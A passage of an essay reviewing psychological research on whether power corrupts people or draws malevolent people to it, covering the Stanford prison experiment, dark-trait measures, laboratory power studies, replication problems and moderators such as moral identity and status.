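# Whether concentrated power makes leaders malevolent, or brings malevolent people to power

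## What is malevolence, and how could power be linked to it?

There are two common explanations for why powerful people often do harm. One is that power makes people worse, and the other is that people who were already worse than average seek power and get it. The historian Lord Acton gave the best-known version of the first explanation in an 1887 letter, where he wrote that power tends to corrupt and that absolute power corrupts absolutely. Both explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about a future in which fewer people hold more power. If power corrupts, even a decent person at the top is a worry, whereas if bad people win power, a great deal depends on how people compete for it.

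### The Stanford Prison Experiment

The Stanford prison experiment, the most famous study on the subject, shows how easily people confuse the two accounts. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues advertised for male college students to join "a psychological study of prison life" at $15 a day. They interviewed the 75 who answered, chose the 24 who seemed most stable and mature, and randomly assigned them to be prisoners or guards in a mock prison in a Stanford basement. According to the University of Melbourne's *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed*, the guards had begun to torment the prisoners by the second day, and later stripped and hooded them and denied them food and sleep. The researchers had planned to run the experiment for two weeks but stopped it after six days.

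Zimbardo took the study as a lesson in how social situations "overwhelm individual dispositions". The popular version is more specifically about power. A retrospective in Stanford Magazine, *a shadowy reminder of an ugly truth*, suggests that not much is left to govern bad behaviour once a person has power and no accountability.

Random assignment does support part of this. Because chance decided who became a guard, a difference in character between guards and prisoners is an unlikely explanation for what the guards did, though with only 24 people, chance could have produced some difference. But randomisation only allows a comparison of guards with prisoners, not with guards whom the researchers left alone or with students who saw the advertisement and did not apply. Both missing comparisons turned out to matter.

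In a recording from the Stanford Prison Experiment that Stanford's library later released, the "warden", a member of the research team, presses a guard who does not want to be harsh. In-Mind's *Doing ill for 'the greater good'* describes the warden's words as "explicit, repeated instructions" to behave in ways that suited the research. Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment* concludes that being given the role of guard did not by itself make people cruel. Thibault Le Texier's *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, published in *American Psychologist* in 2019, reaches a similarly harsh verdict. If the guards were coached, their behaviour is poor evidence about how having power affects people, because a guard who gets rough at the warden's repeated request is obeying someone with power over him.

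Carnahan and McFarland tested whether a study like the Stanford prison experiment attracts a particular kind of volunteer. Their manuscript, *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, was published in 2007 as *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment*. They ran the experiment's original advertisement in three student newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee, with the pay raised to $70 to match inflation, and ran the same text without the words "of prison life" in three others. They rejected 48 applicants who reported mental illness or crime in themselves or their families, or repeated antisocial behaviour. That left 30 volunteers for the study of prison life and 61 for the "psychological study". The prison volunteers scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, Machiavellianism, narcissism and social dominance (a liking for hierarchies in which some groups stand above others), and lower on empathy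 and altruism.

The differences were real but modest. The largest, on aggression, was 0.68 of a point on a five-point scale, and the gap in empathy was 0.25. A statistical model using all seven scores matched 80% of the applicants to the right advertisement, compared with 67% for guessing "psychological study" every time. The model correctly classified only 16 of the 30 prison volunteers, and Carnahan and McFarland infer that the money drew people too.

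Carnahan and McFarland also worried that applicants might have made themselves look tough because they thought a prison study wanted tough people. To check, they asked other students to fill in the questionnaire while imagining that they were answering one advertisement or the other, and the two sets of answers did not differ on any of the seven measures. The check is sensible but imperfect, because these students had no pay at stake. Another weakness is that 12 of the 30 prison volunteers came from two universities that had already carried the neutral advertisement. Replies to the prison advertisement had come in slowly, so the researchers ran it again at those universities.

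More importantly, they never built a prison, so nobody knows whether their volunteers would have behaved any worse than the others. A study from 2004 also can't establish who volunteered in 1971. Scores from the original experiment are suggestive. The Stanford participants averaged about 4.57 on a scale of authoritarianism, compared with 3.78 for the 2,099 people who took it during its development and 4.73 for a sample of inmates at San Quentin prison. However, the comparison figures come from a 1950 book, and the experiment had only 24 students.

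Selection might explain why the abuse became so bad, but not why the guards abused the prisoners, since both came from the same pool of volunteers. The British Psychological Society's summary of the 2007 article quotes the suggestion that similar characters "mutually weakened each other's constraints against abuse". On this view, a group of slightly aggressive young men, none of them remarkable alone, could become much more abusive together than a more ordinary group would have.

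### Malevolence, the dark tetrad and D

People who study long-term risks, meaning events that could destroy humanity's prospects or cause enormous suffering, have recently taken up the question. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argued that rulers with strongly callous or cruel personalities contributed to some of the worst atrocities of the twentieth century. They feared that such a ruler could do far more damage with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They acknowledged that the evidence connecting malevolent leaders to several of the broader dangers they listed, such as war between great powers, was "fairly weak".

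*What is malevolence?*, a follow-up essay from October 2024, defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being, or to fail to value it. Someone who disvalues your well-being wants you to suffer and may accept losses to make it happen. Someone who fails to value it will hurt you if you are in the way but otherwise leave you alone. A hostile ruler is therefore dangerous even when he has nothing to gain, unlike an indifferent one, who is dangerous when other people's interests conflict with his own.

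Psychologists mostly study malevolence through four traits that they call the dark tetrad:

- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, together with entitlement and a readiness to exploit others.
- Machiavellianism combines a view of people as fit for exploitation with a habit of using them strategically.
- Psychopathy includes callousness and a lack of guilt, and also impulsive, reckless and antisocial behaviour.
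- Sadism is enjoyment of other people's suffering, whether one causes it or only watches it.

Older studies often leave out sadism and speak of the dark triad. Psychopathy includes both callous manipulation and impulsivity, which probably have opposite effects on a person's chances of gaining power. Impulsive people tend to get into trouble before they reach office. Althaus and Baumann therefore think that a callous, manipulative person with good impulse control is likely to be more dangerous than one who scores high on every trait, including impulsivity.

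People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others. In 2018 the psychologists Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler proposed that the traits share a common core, the Dark Factor or D, much as scores on different mental tests share a general factor of intelligence. D is the tendency to pursue one's own interests at others' expense, while holding beliefs that justify doing so. Because of these beliefs, a person high in D may feel entirely in the right. D does not capture everything in the separate traits. The definitions of those traits also overlap, so some of the correlation between them may come from questionnaires that ask about similar things.

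*What is malevolence?* reports answers from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries to a short questionnaire on D. Nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them, and about 21% would take a punch if someone they disliked received two. Single answers like these are weak evidence about anyone's character, and some respondents were surely joking. Still, the figures suggest that hostile wishes are not confined to a tiny, recognisable minority.

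### Why traits and behaviour must stay apart

Malevolence is a disposition, while malevolent behaviour is any conduct that harms others or fails to protect them, whatever its cause. A frightened official may sign a cruel order to save his own life, and a callous one may behave impeccably for decades to protect his reputation. People with dark traits can also hold sincere moral convictions, so supporting good causes or acting generously does not rule out those traits.

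Confusing malevolence as a trait with the harm a leader does produces circular arguments. Suppose a historian calls a dictator malevolent because he ordered massacres, and somebody else then cites that dictator as proof that malevolent leaders order massacres. This proves nothing, because the massacres were the evidence for the trait. Althaus and Baumann see a version of this problem in their own argument. They note that historians and journalists probably find more signs of a dark personality in leaders who did great harm, and overlook the same signs in leaders who did good.

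The obvious solution is to measure the trait separately, but this is the field's weakest area. Most measures are questionnaires or interviews, and an intelligent person who wants a job can work out which answers to avoid. People high in dark traits also tend to conceal them. Some also deceive themselves, although several studies find that people have at least partial insight into their own dark traits. This contradicts an old clinical view that psychopaths have none.

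The alternatives also have problems. Colleagues can rate a person, but he may have charmed them, or they may be afraid of him. Clinical records cover people whose lives have gone badly enough to bring them to a therapist or a court, which leaves out the successful ones. Brain scans might be harder to fake, but researchers would have to calibrate them on diagnosed psychopaths, so the scans would have the same gap.

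Estimates of how common these traits are also depend on the cut-off and the test. In one survey of 43,093 American adults, the rate of narcissistic personality disorder was 6.2% if at least one symptom had to cause problems in the person's life, and about 1% if every symptom counted towards the diagnosis had to cause distress or impairment. Estimates of psychopathy in the general population range from 1.2% with the best-known clinical checklist to 4.5% across all instruments. When two studies disagree about how many powerful people are psychopaths, it is worth checking first whether they used the same test.

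The main danger in using questionnaires to compare powerful people with everyone else is that one group may conceal more than the other. A candidate for high office has more to lose from an honest answer than an anonymous student. If candidates conceal more, questionnaires will understate any extra malevolence among them, or hide it altogether.

### Four links between power and harm

*What is malevolence?* ends with a list of open research questions. One is whether concentrating power in fewer hands would also put it in more malevolent hands. Another is how much power increases people's tendency to behave malevolently.

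Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of ministers would take a bribe but only 10% of ordinary citizens would. Suppose also that 18% of all ministers would have taken one had they remained private citizens. Selection then accounts for 8 of the 20 percentage points between the groups, and holding office accounts for 12. Separating the two effects requires the 18% figure, which nobody can observe because the ministers did not remain private citizens. Most of the ingenuity in this research goes into estimating it.

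Even with that number, the sum could be misleading. Some ministers may always have been willing to cheat, but held back as citizens only because they feared getting caught. Their cheating in office would count towards the 12 points even though their dispositions never changed. So it helps to distinguish four links between power and harm.

One possible link is selection, meaning that malevolent people may seek, win or keep power more often than others do. To show this, researchers need to measure people before they have power, because power may already have changed sitting leaders. They can then compare those who compete for power with those who do not, winners with losers, and long careers with short ones. Carnahan and McFarland's study provides this kind of evidence, but only about who seeks power. Societies that chose rulers by lot or by birth offer another comparison. In a note to *Reducing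 long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann point out that such rulers should be about as malevolent as the general population. That seems right for rulers chosen by lot, but it is less clear for hereditary rulers, because growing up expecting to rule might itself change an heir.

*Changed dispositions.* Power may make a person who cared about others care less. The ideal test would measure the same people before and after they gain power and compare them with similar people who narrowly missed it. A real change of disposition should show up in parts of life where power brings no advantage, and it should persist after they leave office. Dark traits seem fairly stable over a lifetime, which is some reason to doubt that power changes them, though studies of ordinary lives include few people who became rulers. Questionnaires may also mislead, because someone who has just become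 untouchable has less reason to hide these traits. A higher score might therefore reflect greater honesty rather than a change in character.

Power may remove restraints on a malevolent disposition that was there from the beginning, by taking away the fear of punishment or supplying the means to act. If so, power should widen the differences between people. Those high in dark traits should behave much worse once they have it, while kind people should change little or even use it kindly. Restoring oversight should bring back the old behaviour, which it would not do if power had changed what the person wanted. Removing restraints is especially troublesome if the contest for power selects for people who hide their intentions well, because others may be unable to judge the winner reliably until after he has won.

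*Ruthless contests.* Struggles for power can reward cruelty from anybody. A ruler with an ordinary personality may jail a rival because he expects the rival to jail him. If the contest drives the harm, the harm should rise and fall with the threat to the ruler's position, and successors with quite different characters should act in much the same way in the same situation. This explanation overlaps with selection, because a contest that rewards ruthless acts will favour people who find such acts easy. Measuring the contestants' personalities beforehand can again separate the two. If the winners were no more malevolent than the losers at the start, the contest changed how they behaved but did not select for malevolence.

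Power is secure when its holder does not expect to lose it or to be punished for using it. Secure power should make a ruler less cruel if he was cruel because he feared losing a ruthless contest for power, but more cruel if fear had been restraining him.

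## Do people given power in experiments behave worse?

Experiments can provide the figure missing from the example of the bribable ministers, because a researcher who assigns power at random can compare the people who got it with a similar group who did not. However, the power is small and lasts minutes, and the researcher has to decide what counts as power in a room of students.

### Three ways of giving people power

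The easiest way to study power in an experiment is to ask people to remember having it. Researchers usually cite *From Power to Action* (Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee, 2003) for the technique. Some participants write about a time when they had power over someone else, others write about a time when someone had power over them, and then everyone does a seemingly unrelated task. Psychologists call this a prime. It gives nobody control over anything, so at best it shows how feeling powerful affects behavior. Even that is uncertain, because remembering being in charge may also put people in a good mood, and remembering a bullying boss may make them anxious or angry.

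Researchers can instead assign people a role, such as manager or worker. This is closer to real power if the manager's decisions affect the worker. But participants already know how bosses are supposed to act, and some will act that way because the role calls for it. The coached guards in the Stanford prison experiment are an extreme example.

A more demanding method is to let some participants decide how much real money others take home. This fits the definition of power as control over resources that other people depend on, and it means that selfishness costs others money. In their review of the field, *Interpersonal Power*, Sturm and Antonakis (2014) complained that researchers had neglected tests with real stakes. They also worried about demand effects, which arise when participants guess what the researcher expects and act accordingly. Participants who have just written a page about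 being in charge can easily guess the topic. Real stakes help because pleasing the researcher now costs money, but participants may also treat the task as a game they are supposed to win.

Whatever its method, an experiment that compares only powerful people with powerless ones can't show whether power made one group more selfish or powerlessness made the other more careful. To tell these effects apart, researchers need a third group that is neither powerful nor powerless.

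### Kipnis's managers

In the classic role experiment, published in 1972 as *Does Power Corrupt?*, the psychologist David Kipnis put 28 business students in charge of workers on a simulated task. Half of the students had powers such as raising or cutting pay and transferring workers. The others could only persuade. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*, an undergraduate thesis by MacLellan (2013), reports that the managers with these powers tried to influence their workers 198 times and relied on persuasion in only 32 of those attempts (16%). The managers without these powers used persuasion every time.

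Calling this corruption is a stretch, because the managers without powers could only use persuasion, and a manager who offers a slow worker a raise has not obviously done anything wrong. But the managers with powers also rated their workers lower, and the more often they had tried to influence a worker, the less they valued that worker. Managers without powers were almost three times as likely to attribute the workers' effort to the workers' own motivation. When Kipnis asked whether they would like to meet a worker for a coffee or a Coke, 79% of the managers without powers said yes, compared with 35% of those with powers.

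Kipnis's explanation was that a manager who controls pay comes to believe that pay, or his own command, is what makes people work, so he gives the workers no credit. This inference is partly reasonable, because if you promise someone two dollars and she speeds up, the money is a plausible cause. The low ratings of the workers are harder to justify, because the workers were fictitious and Kipnis had fixed their output in advance. Still, each group had only 14 managers, so the gap over coffee is about 5 people against 11.

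In 2013 MacLellan looked for a replication of Kipnis's experiment and asked several well-known researchers on power whether they knew of one, but found none. In his own attempt, seven participants made 28 attempts at influence, only two of which involved a threat of punishment. He took this as a sign that norms about management had changed since 1972. But every participant with power also offered a raise for better work, and he did not count those offers as uses of power. If he had, his managers would have looked much more like Kipnis's. Seven participants are too few to settle the question, but the study does show how much the headline figure depends on whether a raise counts as a use of power.

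### The approach and inhibition theory

Most of the later experiments start from a theory that Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson published in 2003 as *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*. Its premise is that powerful people have access to more money, praise and freedom than others do, and that other people are less able to interfere with them or punish them. It also holds that powerless people face more threats and depend more on what others think.

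Keltner and his colleagues then connect these surroundings to two tendencies: approach, the pursuit of rewards, and inhibition, which makes people stop, look for danger and check how others are reacting. They propose that having power strengthens approach and lacking it strengthens inhibition. They therefore expect powerful people to feel more cheerful, notice opportunities more than risks, judge others quickly and often by stereotype, and act on their desires with less restraint from other people's disapproval.

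On this account, power leads to harm when the powerful person wants something that conflicts with other people's interests, but it does not create a wish to hurt anyone. It should also make a generous person more openly generous. Of the four links between power and harm, this is mostly the removal of restraints.

Evidence that people with power are more watchful and hesitant than a neutral group would count against the theory. If the powerful behaved just like the neutral group and only the powerless differed, the half of the theory about power itself would fail. If power made people selfish whatever they wanted beforehand, the theory would also have to include a change in what they care about. The theory's weakness is that almost any behaviour can be explained as something the person secretly wanted, so a fair test has to establish people's wishes before giving them power.

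The early experiments by Galinsky and colleagues fit the theory rather well. Participants with power in a group task were more likely to take another card in a simulated game of blackjack. People who had recalled having power were more likely to do something about an annoying fan blowing on them. In a third experiment, recalling power led people to act in a social dilemma, where private and common interests conflict, whether the action helped or hurt the group. These results are evidence that power makes people act, but they provide little evidence that it makes them act badly.

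In two experiments reported in *Power can increase but also decrease cheating*, Lamprinakos, Santos and colleagues (2024) had people write down thoughts for or against cheating before recalling or experiencing power. Feeling powerful increased cheating among those who had written in favour of it and reduced it among those who had written against it.

### Seeing things from where others stand

If power makes people less attentive to others, powerful people should be worse at imagining what others see. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2006) tested this by asking 57 students to recall either having power over someone or someone having power over them, and then to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. You can draw the E so that it reads correctly to you, as if you were looking out through your forehead, or to a person facing you. Of the students who recalled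 having power, 33% drew it for themselves, compared with 12% of the others, a difference of a few people in a sample this size.

The result became famous, but forgetting which way a letter faces doesn't show that someone cares less about other people, and a skilled manipulator would probably do well on the test. People in powerful roles also aren't always less attentive. In a 2001 study that MacLellan reviews, Overbeck and Park assigned people to play professors or students and had them exchange emails about a meeting. The "professors" later remembered more details of the exchange than the "students" did, possibly because being in charge made them feel responsible for it.

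In *Power Changes How the Brain Responds to Others* (2014), Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi looked for a similar effect in the brain. When you watch somebody do something, your brain partly activates the networks you would use to do it yourself, which researchers call motor resonance. The Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head* describes the procedure. Participants wrote about having power, about being in someone else's power, or about the previous day. They then watched a video of a person squeezing a rubber ball while the researchers applied magnetic pulses to the brain through the scalp and measured how strongly the motor system responded. The high-power group showed less resonance than the low-power group.

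The Association presents this as evidence that power impedes the brain's "empathic functioning", a much broader claim than a response to a hand squeezing a ball can support. Mirroring a movement may contribute to understanding people, but it is very different from caring when they suffer, and the experiment gave participants no opportunity to help or harm anyone. Hogeveen and his colleagues also emphasise the difference between the high-power and low-power groups. Some of that difference may reflect extra attention in the low-power group, who had just remembered being at another person's mercy and so had good reason to watch what others were doing.

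### Hypocrisy, and a co-author who committed fraud

The best-known experiments on morality are in *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, 2010). The paper predicted that power would make people stricter about other people's conduct and laxer about their own. In the first of its five experiments, 61 Dutch students recalled a time when they had power or a time when they lacked it. Half of them then judged how acceptable it is to overstate travel expenses. The other half rolled two ten-sided dice in a closed cubicle and reported the result, from 0 to 99. They received that many tickets for a lottery with prizes of up to €100. The researchers could not tell who had lied, but honest reports should average about 50, so a much higher group average means that somebody cheated. The students who had recalled having power claimed more tickets than those who had recalled lacking it.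 They also condemned overstating expenses more, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Three further experiments asked students to rate an offence on a nine-point scale, either as something they might do themselves or as something another person might do. The researchers changed both the offence and the method of inducing power:

| How students got power | Offence | High power: own / others' | Low power: own / others' |
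|---|---|---|---|
| Role of prime minister or civil servant | Speeding when late | 7.63 / 6.33 | 7.23 / 7.33 |
| Recalling power or its absence | Hiding income from the tax office | 7.57 / 6.63 | 6.84 / 7.70 |

In the remaining experiment, a word puzzle brought power to mind, and the offence was keeping an abandoned stolen bicycle. The high-power students rated it 4.43 for themselves and 2.93 for others, where higher numbers mean more acceptable. So people with power excused themselves more than they excused others, while people without it did the opposite or made no distinction. In a fifth experiment, people showed the same double standard when they recalled power they thought they deserved, but not when they recalled power they thought they had no right to.

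Only the dice experiment measured what people did, while the rest recorded opinions about imaginary offences. Thinking that you may speed when you are late is also a fairly minor fault.

One reason for doubt is that the second author, the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel, was exposed in 2011 for a long record of inventing data. Levelt (2013), who chaired the investigation, counted 55 fraudulent papers among Stapel's 137 publications and another 10 with serious evidence of fraud. Lammers had written on his university web page that he had collected all the data reported there or personally overseen their collection, and that he had left off one article he was unsure of. The Tilburg University magazine Univers compared his list with Stapel's in *All research done by Stapel under scrutiny* (2011). The only joint article missing from Lammers's list was about power and income, so *Power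 Increases Hypocrisy* was on it. Tilburg's repository marks another of their papers, *Power increases infidelity among men and women* (2011), as not fraudulent, which is reassuring about the collaboration but does not clear the hypocrisy experiments. As of May 2026, the publisher's page for *Power Increases Hypocrisy* showed no retraction notice with the abstract.

So Lammers probably collected real data, though this conclusion rests partly on his own word. Even honest data can mislead. By convention, researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Several results in the paper are close to that threshold: 4% for the extra lottery tickets, 8% for the stricter judgments, 6.8% for the main test in the speeding experiment and 6% for the double standard about the bicycle. With about 15 students in each cell of the first experiment,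 a difference had to reach roughly three quarters of a standard deviation to be significant. If the true effect is smaller than that, an experiment of this size will usually detect it only when chance exaggerates it.

The paper's statistics also don't match its description of the method, which gives 88 participants for the tax experiment and 42 for the bicycle experiment. The figures printed with the main tests imply 72 and 74. These may be only clerical errors, but the paper is still a weak basis for estimating how much power increases cheating.

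### Leaders who divided real money

The most useful laboratory evidence comes from Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). They made some participants leaders and gave them complete control over how to pay themselves and their followers. Leaders could choose an option that served the group or one, which the researchers called antisocial, that increased their own earnings but reduced the total the group received.

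The researchers varied power in two ways, by changing how many followers a leader had and how many payment options he could choose from. In the first study (478 participants), more followers and more options each independently predicted more corruption. The second study (240 participants) followed leaders over time. Leaders who had scored as more honest made fewer antisocial decisions at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among leaders who had a lot of power and whose testosterone was high before the experiment.

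This is much better evidence than a recalled memory, because the leaders had real control and someone lost real money. It is less clear evidence about the leaders' characters. If having more options gives a leader a more profitable way to shortchange followers, he can take more than before even though his wishes haven't changed. Having more followers may also increase how much he can gain. In both cases, power would have let him act on selfishness he already had.

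Giurge and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these possibilities in a similar game, with either one follower or three. They measured how far leaders reasoned from moral principles as well as what they did with the money. Leaders with more followers reasoned less from principle, and there was suggestive evidence that this led them to take more. Having more options also led leaders to make self-interested choices more often, but not through its effect on their moral reasoning. If these results hold up, commanding more people comes closer to changing how a leader thinks, while having more options seems mostly to let him do what he already wanted to do.

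The best argument that power does more than expose bad people is that the honest leaders in the study by Bendahan and his colleagues started out better and still got worse. But leaders also learn over repeated decisions that nobody retaliates, and that would make people who were honest partly out of caution behave worse too. To rule that out, the experiment would need another stage, in which the leaders had lost their power and had nothing to gain by treating people badly.

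Mead et al. (2018) tested for a change in personality more directly, by giving people power and then measuring the exploitative and entitled side of narcissism, which earlier research had linked to a wide range of harmful behaviour. Power raised scores on this component among people whose testosterone was already high. Such a change in a trait measure is rare in this literature, but it does not establish a lasting change of character. Someone made boss for half an hour may agree that he deserves special treatment because the role temporarily entitles him to it.

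### Which findings hold up

The most direct check on the perspective-taking work was *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole et al., 2016), which repeated ten published experiments with more than 3,000 people, at 20 universities and online. One came from the same 2006 paper as the letter-on-the-forehead experiment. Participants recalled having or lacking power, then read a message whose sarcasm was obvious only to someone who knew the background, and judged how a reader without that knowledge would take it. In the original study, people who recalled having power were more likely to assume that others knew what they knew. In the replication, the difference was close to zero.

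The forehead experiment used a different task, so this does not refute it. But the forehead experiment, the dice experiment on hypocrisy and the study of motor resonance all used the same kind of prime on far fewer people. If writing about power has so little effect on perspective-taking in a sample of thousands, a large effect in a sample of 60 needs strong independent support before anyone relies on it.

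Studies that use posture to make people feel powerful have a similar problem. Lamprinakos and his colleagues cite a 2013 study by Yap and others, who had people sit or stand in expansive poses to make them feel powerful. Those who felt powerful were more likely to keep the $8 that an experimenter handed them "by mistake" instead of the promised $4. When Ranehill and colleagues (2015) tested power poses on 200 people, the poses made participants say they felt more powerful but had no detectable effect on their hormones or their willingness to take risks. Ranehill's team did not test stealing, but their results show that a technique can reliably change how powerful people say they feel without detectably changing what they do.

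Researchers have also tested priming outside the laboratory. An LSE blog post describes a field experiment in which 108 managers were followed for ten workdays and began half of them with an exercise designed to make them feel powerful. The managers reported treating colleagues more abusively on those days. The experiment has the advantage of studying real managers with real subordinates, but it relied on the managers' reports of their own behavior, on days when they had been reminded of their power.

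The money games deserve the most weight because they don't rely on participants recalling a memory or holding a pose, and two teams have found that leaders with more discretion act more selfishly. The size of the effect depends on what the game allows leaders to take, so these results don't give a general figure for how much power corrupts. The best estimate for the effect of recalling a memory of power on perspective-taking is about zero. Kipnis's finding that managers with power over their workers look down on them is plausible, but it rests on 28 students.

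### From minutes of small power to years of great power

Laboratory experiments probably understate what power can do. A student leader has no flatterers, has no time to get used to being obeyed, and knows that the university would not let him do serious harm. Among the leaders Bendahan and his colleagues followed, the effect of power showed up over repeated decisions, and a ruler can hold power for a decade rather than a few rounds of a game.

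Laboratory experiments may also overstate the effect of power. The feeling of being in charge is new in an experiment and may fade as people get used to it. Participants usually don't know the people they are shortchanging and won't have to work with them again, whereas most managers depend on their staff's continued cooperation. Many real positions also come with duties and a reputation to protect. Nobody knows how these considerations balance out, so scaling up a laboratory effect to match a ruler's power would be guesswork.

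A student alone in a cubicle with two dice, or a leader with complete control over other people's pay, has power that is small but secure until the session ends. The experiments may therefore resemble unaccountable rule more than elected office. But they leave out the struggle to get and keep power. No student leader has a rival who might jail him, so these studies cannot show how much of a real ruler's cruelty comes from fear.

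## Whom does power make worse, and under what conditions?

If power makes people worse on average, it could make everyone a little worse, or it could make some people much worse while others stay the same or improve. Many psychologists lean towards the second possibility. They think power mostly frees people to act on what they already value, so that selfish people become more openly selfish and considerate people more openly considerate. The popular version of this idea is that power reveals character. Sturm and Antonakis note that power usually makes people feel entitled but does not always have bad consequences, and suggest that individual differences may explain why.

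If they are right, people's values should predict their behaviour better when they have power than when they don't.

### Communal people and moral people

Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001), in *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power*, compared people with a communal orientation to people with an exchange orientation. Communal people help others who need it, without keeping track of what they are owed. Exchange-oriented people expect to get back about as much as they give. Chen and her colleagues predicted that communal people would associate power with responsibility, and exchange-oriented people would associate it with getting what they want.

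In three studies, researchers hinted at power without drawing participants' attention to it. The first study used words, and the other two used features of the surroundings, such as a professor's chair. After these hints, communal participants behaved in socially responsible ways, while exchange-oriented participants focused more on their own interests.

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, found a similar split in a survey of working adults and in a laboratory experiment. The split depended on moral identity, meaning how important being a moral person is to someone's self-image. The experiment used a commons dilemma, where each person can take from a shared pool but everyone loses if people take too much. People with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while those with a strong moral identity acted less selfishly. DeCelles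 and her colleagues attribute this to moral awareness, because feeling powerful made people with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of a decision and those with a weak one less alert.

This differs slightly from revealing character. If power makes someone less likely to notice that a decision has a moral side, it has changed how he thinks, even if he already tended to overlook it. An exchange-oriented person might also treat his friends well for years and become selfish only in jobs he regards as a reward.

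In both papers, the researchers could control who felt powerful, but not who had which values. Communal people probably differ from exchange-oriented people in other ways, and one of those differences could explain the results. Neither trait is malevolence, since expecting a fair return is an ordinary way to deal with colleagues, and having a weak moral identity doesn't mean wanting to hurt anybody. The experiments did not test whether power brings out the worst in callous or sadistic people, though it's natural to guess that it would.

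Power may also do more than amplify people's existing traits, since even the honest leaders in the money games got worse. Both accounts are probably partly right. Power seems to make many people more self-interested when they can profit from it, but some people's values are strong enough to counter this effect.

### How an average can hide the harm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 supervisors each have a $100 bonus to share with one subordinate. While the two have an equal say, every pair splits the money evenly. The company then gives the supervisors sole control. Sixty of them feel responsible for their subordinates and keep $40 each, while the other forty keep $65 each.

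The supervisors now keep 60 × $40 + 40 × $65 = $5,000, or $50 each on average, as before. A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that power had no effect on selfishness, even though 40 subordinates now get $35 instead of $50. The effect would be visible in the spread, because supervisors who used to keep the same amount now keep either $40 or $65.

Gains and losses also cancel out in an average, even when they fall on different people. If every subordinate needs $40 for the rent, forty of them can no longer pay it, and the extra $10 that the other sixty receive doesn't help those forty. This matters more when the stakes are higher, since a kind governor in one province does not make up for a massacre in another.

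The average also depends on the mix of people. If 60 of the supervisors were selfish and 40 responsible, they would keep $55 on average, and the same power would appear to corrupt. So even a perfect experiment on students would not show the average effect of power on politicians, unless politicians were a similar mix of people.

### Feeling incompetent or looked down on

As well as having their own values, people in powerful positions may feel out of their depth or resent how others treat them, and power can give them a chance to take those feelings out on someone.

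In four studies, Fast and Chen (2009), in *When the Boss Feels Inadequate*, found that power went with more aggression among people who felt incompetent in the area where they had power. They measured people's power at work in two studies, asked people to recall a role in another, and assigned power in the laboratory in the last. They explain this aggression as a reaction to a threatened ego. In two of the studies, they also raised some participants' sense of self-worth, and the extra aggression disappeared.

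That last step is the most informative because it shows that the aggression depended on something the researchers could change in a single session. If the aggression came from a fixed taste for cruelty, a compliment should not have removed it. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Simple 'Thanks' Can Tame the Barking Boss* discusses how appreciation may calm a harsh manager. It may, but then the victims have to soothe the bully, and a leader who hears only praise will also be slow to learn that he is failing.

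In another experiment, *The destructive nature of power without status* (Fast, Halevy and Galinsky, 2012) studied disrespect by separating power from status, meaning the respect and admiration that other people give. The researchers told 213 students that they would work in the same imaginary consulting firm as a partner they would never meet. Some became "Idea Producers", a role that other students supposedly admired. The rest became "Workers", who did menial jobs such as checking for typos and whom other students supposedly looked down on.

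Every participant then chose, from a list of ten, the tasks their partner had to do to enter a draw for $50. An earlier group of students had rated five of the tasks as the most demeaning, including barking like a dog and saying "I am filthy" five times. In the high-power condition, the partner could do nothing in return. In the low-power condition, a partner who disliked the chosen tasks could remove the participant from the draw.

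Participants with power but no status chose 1.12 demeaning tasks on average, compared with 0.67 for those who had both. The gap is about 0.4 of a standard deviation, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 3% of the time. Status made no significant difference among the low-power participants. Those with both power and status were no more demeaning than the low-power groups, so neither power nor low status alone was enough to make people more demeaning. This suggests that being disrespected gave participants a motive to demean others, which power left them free to act on.

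The effect was fairly mild. Even the worst group chose only about one of the five demeaning tasks, and one of the five was counting backwards from 500 in sevens, which is more tedious than humiliating. Fast and his colleagues suggest that the guards in the Stanford prison experiment behaved badly because they had power without respect, but that is hard to judge because the guards were coached. A dictator has plenty of official status, so the finding may apply better to guards, clerks and minor officials than to the person at the top, unless he suspects that the respect he gets is fake.

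Later research on status has mixed results. *Lacking status hinders prosocial behavior among the powerful* reports a survey of 78 full-time workers and an experiment with 142 people. In both, powerful people were less helpful when they had low status, but people without power were not. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) includes a study of 150 people who played a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. People who saw themselves as more powerful gave more away, and people who saw themselves as having higher status gave less. The earlier studies looked at power combined with low status, so this result doesn't contradict them, but it is evidence against a simple rule that respect makes people kinder.

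### Leaders who might lose their position

*The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports five experiments on when leaders put their own position above the good of their group. *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016) describes how the experiments worked.

Participants first filled in a questionnaire about two motives, dominance and prestige. People high in dominance motivation agree with statements such as "I would enjoy having authority over people". People high in prestige motivation want others to admire them and come to them for advice. Both motives involve wanting high rank, so they often go together. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of each while holding the other constant.

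The researchers then put each participant in one of three conditions. Unstable leaders directed the group's task, evaluated the other members and decided their pay, but the researchers told them roles might change depending on how everyone performed. Stable leaders had the same authority and knew they would keep it. In the third condition, all members had equal authority and pay.

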